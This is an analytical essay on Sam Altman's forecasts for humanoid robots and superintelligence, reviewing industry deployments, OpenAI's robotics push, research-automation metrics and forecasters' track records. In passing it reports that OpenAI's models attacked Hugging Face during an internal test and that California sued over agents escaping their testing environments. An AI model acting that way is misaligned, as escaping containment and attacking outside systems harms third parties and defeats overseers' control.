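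Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and wants to be sure they won't wear out after a month of use. To make up for the lack of data, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in its Optimus Academy. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* reported in December that he expected large-scale production in the last quarter of 2027. If that slips by a quarter, Optimus will do almost nothing to fulfil the essay's forecast.

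Other manufacturers have done better. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts on a production line at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about eleven months. The work was useful, but it was one repetitive job. In China, Counterpoint Research reports that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on lines for consumer electronics and car components, and that the start-up Galbot tested its robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. These look like the first steps from trials to routine use, though shipments and targets don't measure how much work the robots complete.

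### Homes and remote operators

Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different and may have small children in it. The best-known home humanoid on sale is NEO, from 1X, a company OpenAI had invested in. 1X began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did for her. 1X planned for NEO to do simple tasks alone and for an employee to take over, with the owner's permission, for chores it couldn't do alone.

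This can be a sensible way to start, since 1X collects data for its next model from each session. But a buyer may be paying for remote human labour as well as a robot, so the sale of a home humanoid is weak evidence of its autonomy. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of the work humanoids do worldwide depends on teleoperation. Companies could release their intervention rates to convince doubters, as some developers of self-driving cars have had to do in California, and it is a little suspicious that so few volunteer them.

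### OpenAI goes back to building robots

OpenAI had begun to rebuild its robotics team before Altman made his forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* describes the team's first three advertised roles, for a sensor engineer, a mechanical engineer and a project manager. OpenAI had also taken stakes in 1X and Figure, according to Ticong (2026) in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*. Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025 and chose to develop its own AI.

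In May 2026 Altman announced a wider recruitment drive. The Decoder reports that the new team grew out of OpenAI's research on simulating the world, which had also absorbed the staff of its discontinued video app, Sora. OpenAI wants its robots to start by helping specialists build infrastructure, and it imagines everyone eventually having a personal robot.

Altman committed himself further in late August, telling the journalist Alex Heath, "We will definitely do a humanoid", and saying OpenAI would make robots of other shapes too. Mossalgue dates the interview to 26 August and attributes it to TIME, while Humanoid.guide attributes the same statement to the Sources podcast. At that point, OpenAI had shown no prototype and had named no delivery date, production target or manufacturing partner.

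In the autumn, Altman said, "I think we’ll have a cool demo in 2027", according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026), a story by bdnews24.com. He thought humanoids were unlikely to be a common sight on the streets for several more years. If OpenAI expects only a demonstration in 2027, other companies will have to fulfil the essay's forecast.

Altman also seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about the main obstacle. In 2025 he reportedly said that bodies lagged behind the AI, but in 2026 he called the robot's design "less important than really figuring out the brain". OpenAI's hiring suggests that he still worries about the body. Forbes found 19 open robotics positions, four of them focused on actuators, and bdnews24.com later counted 27 vacancies. OpenAI has advertised for a manager to take actuators from early prototypes through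 reliability testing, and the notes to Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* confirm that Altman intends the company to produce its own.

### The roboticists' doubts

Developers hope that robots will learn to use their hands from videos and demonstrations. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that this approach leaves out touch, which people rely on constantly when they handle things. Speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, and there is no comparable tradition for touch. Brooks also thinks that full-size walking robots are unsafe to stand near. A robot twice as tall as another of the same build weighs about eight times as much, so a large robot may not fall safely even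 if a small one does. He expects that in 15 years most successful "humanoids" will move on wheels and have hands unlike ours.

Others in the field share some of these doubts. Cosima du Pasquier, whose start-up Haptica Robotics works on giving robots a sense of touch, told Fortune (2025) that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb" and that much of the research is still to be done. She would benefit if companies agreed with her about touch, but Musk, who has the opposite incentive, also says the hands aren't ready.

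One reply is that companies can collect the missing data by putting force sensors in robot fingers and recording millions of grips, which is a major reason to own a fleet. Dactyl learned finger movements from simulation years ago with far less computing power, and Figure's months at BMW suggest that a robot can repeatedly handle at least one kind of part without a human sense of touch. Manufacturers can also avoid some of the problem by using grippers and wheels, as Galbot does with its two-armed S1.

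This reply is convincing for factories, where an employer can choose the tasks and keep people out of the way. It is much less convincing for homes, where the robot has to handle whatever is lying around and mustn't fall on anyone. Switching to wheels also means accepting part of Brooks's point. A wheeled robot with two grippers could fully satisfy the 2027 forecast, but it wouldn't quite fit the humanoid Altman described on the podcast.

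### Which way the evidence points

The evidence favours Altman's forecast for 2027, at least in factories. Robots with general-purpose AI already do some useful work there, and Counterpoint Research expects more trials to become large deployments. Developers have not yet proved that one machine can move between several jobs without engineers reprogramming it or a person standing by, and they have a little over a year left to do so. A few hundred robots doing this, with published intervention rates, would be more convincing than another 50,000 shipments.

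The forecast for 2030 to 2035 is harder to judge. Shipments are growing quickly, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 for 2030, so a shortage of humanoids is unlikely to make it fail. Capable humanoids in industry look more likely than not by 2035, given how much the AI has improved in eighteen months. Reliable humanoids that can do most household chores are closer to even odds, because hands have improved more slowly than the models that control them and years of wear are hard to simulate.

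## Superintelligence, and a society that feels much the same

Altman made two claims about superintelligence on the podcast, and a person could accept one without accepting the other. He said that extremely capable models were coming and that society might change surprisingly little.

Altman said that OpenAI's technical predictions had held up, but admitted that he had expected society to feel more different if they did. He also suggested that a machine with an IQ of 400 might leave daily life much as it was, which extrapolates well beyond this experience. The models of 2025 mostly helped people do their existing jobs, so it isn't very surprising that those jobs survived. A machine that did the same jobs better than anyone alive could have quite different effects.

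### Altman's later statements

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, no model could do things that people can't. He thought that in another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, which would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks before very long. Society could then carry on as before only if people found new tasks about as fast as they lost old ones, which is roughly what he had predicted on the podcast that they would do.

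OpenAI set itself more precise targets that autumn. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* forecast only "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. That forecast was too cautious about mathematics, where more significant discoveries came in 2026.

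In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint for superintelligence. At the launch, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Altman said, "we believe we are very close now". The speakers discussed benefits that workers would keep when they changed jobs, taxes that depend less on wages, and perhaps a 32-hour work week if AI disrupted employment. OpenAI wouldn't need such a plan if it were sure society would stay the same, though Altman allowed that "maybe no change at all is required".

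One speaker, apparently Altman, compared the moment to a long walk he took just before the lockdowns of 2020, past restaurants full of people who didn't know what was coming. The models had already reached a new level, he said, but "society has not digested them yet". If this was Altman, his emphasis had shifted since the podcast, from wondering whether society would change much at all to describing a delay.

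In July, days after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In September he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". He suspected that progress on safety would set the pace from then on.

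### Did the words change their meaning?

Most people who talk about the singularity mean something more dramatic than Altman does. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book helped popularise the term, expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts such an unmistakable change with Altman's version, which begins while people are still in control and life still seems normal. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that this hadn't happened.

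Altman had used "singularity" in his gentler sense since his June 2025 essay, so he didn't redefine it in 2026. But a gradual singularity has no clear beginning, so nobody could have proved him wrong in July.

Altman's milestones also come in an unusual order. In July he placed the world in the singularity, but by early September he was comparing an upcoming OpenAI model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, and superintelligence is supposed to come after it. At a preview of the model, Astra, Altman said he expected it to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". The programmer Willison (2026) joked that OpenAI's "new AGI" was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

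The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that sceptics also play a "neverending shell game", dismissing each achievement as soon as AI manages it and naming another that would really impress them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

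The test Altman gave Die Welt is more useful than any of these labels. AI has arguably passed it in mathematics by solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which people had failed to solve for decades. But two mathematicians were close behind, and nobody can show that humans would never have solved it without AI. The test is also easier to pass than the ordinary standard for superintelligence, which is beating the best humans at most kinds of intellectual work, including those where no computer can check the answer.

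### How much research AI can do alone

AI research is a good place to look for this broader ability because it requires both programming and judgment about what to try. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its first target, a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

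OpenAI set this goal, defined it and measured the result. It reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Neither fact contradicts OpenAI's claim, since an intern works under direction, but agents would need to improve a lot to become the automated researcher of 2028.

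OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The real gain is larger than it looks if they handed over harder jobs as the agents improved, and smaller if they learned to keep back the jobs that agents fail at. The rate at which agents succeeded unaided also varied a lot with the kind of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

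These weak spots limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose agents did half of all the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed. Research would go twice as fast, and making the agents better at their half wouldn't make it any faster. In general, if agents take over a share *p* of the work, they can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), so a tenfold gain would require them to do at least 90% of it. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and adds that computing power may become another.

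Anthropic may already have reached a doubling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

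METR has also tested models on a new set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended than before, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI with these gaps doesn't yet exceed the best humans at most intellectual work.

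### Patel and Erdil on how soon

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gaps will close quickly. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He thinks automated research will then fit so much progress into a single year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

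The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him and is one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel and Erdil disagree less than the years 2030 and 2040 suggest, because the dates are for different events. AI could outdo every expert long before it took over all human work, which would also require good robots and willing customers. A one-in-five chance of something this big within about two years is also substantial. Patel's argument is weakest where it moves from work with checkable answers to work that needs judgment, which is the step METR's tests bear on. Altman's date of 2030 sounded bold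 in 2025 but now falls in the middle of the range of forecasts.

### Jobs, profits and politics

So far, the economy looks much as Altman suggested it might. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), close to its level when the podcast came out. Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share hadn't grown.

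Politics has changed more. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. California sued in November over at least 80 incidents in which, its attorney general said, OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments.

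Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. Someone whose town has just voted on a data center might reasonably say that society feels different, even if their own job hasn't changed.

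### Slow adoption and weak effects

There are two explanations for why such capable models have had so little effect on employment and profits. One is slow adoption, where the models could do the work but most organisations haven't given it to them. The other is weak effects, where organisations use the models but gain little.

The Census figure is evidence of slow adoption, since a business can't gain much directly from something it doesn't use. Speakers at OpenAI's April event saw the same problem among the public. They thought many people try a chatbot every few months, leave it on the default setting, and never find out what the strongest models can do. If slow adoption is the main problem, large effects are coming even if the models stop improving.

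McKinsey's figure suggests that AI's effects are weak, because most of the companies it surveys already use AI in some form. Patel (2026) offers a reason for this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, even though he expects superintelligence soon. He argues that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. An employee who has spent six months at a firm knows its customers and remembers last month's mistakes, while a model may have to start each task without that experience. If Patel is right, spreading the same models to more firms would have disappointing results, and large effects will require better models.

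Profit is an imperfect measure, though. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving their profits unchanged.

OpenAI's staff adopted AI early and heavily, so their experience helps separate the two explanations. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the coding agents. This suggests strong effects where adoption is nearly complete. But the models are best at programming, and a hospital that copied OpenAI might gain much less. Both explanations are probably right, to degrees that vary by industry.

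Neither explanation supports Altman's boldest suggestion, about the machine with an IQ of 400. If adoption is slow, society will change late, and if effects are weak, it will change when the models improve. Altman's better argument is that people prefer dealing with other people. At the April event a speaker, again apparently Altman, said he had visited a café where a robot made the coffee and was surprised to miss the barista. Such preferences would preserve some jobs however capable machines became, but they don't guarantee enough jobs or good wages.

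### Sales pitches and track records

Some critics don't think Altman's forecasts deserve this much analysis. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (April 2026) dismisses many of his statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thinking about the future. Its main target is the essay, which it mocks for mentioning no real downsides. That is a little unfair, since Altman wrote in it that whole classes of jobs would go away.

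But even his warnings can work as advertising. Warning that a model will sober everybody implies that it is powerful, and he gave this warning when OpenAI was about to release a model. However, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which would be expensive to do just for show. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

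The best reply to the critics is to compare predictions with what happened, as Todd did in October 2026 for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

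Todd's scoring mainly covers measurable quantities, such as benchmark results, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

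Other records are less favorable to the optimists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists only one success among five settled forecasts, and counts Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The site picks the most prominent predictions, though, which are probably bolder than average. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a coding benchmark on which forecasters expected a score near 90%, but the best models ended the year closer to 80%.

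Todd's finding about company leaders is a reason to add some time to Altman's dates, but not to ignore them. It is less relevant to Altman's view of society. Todd didn't grade the Uncapped interview, and Altman gave no number for "much the same". Todd did check the common expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and found it correct.
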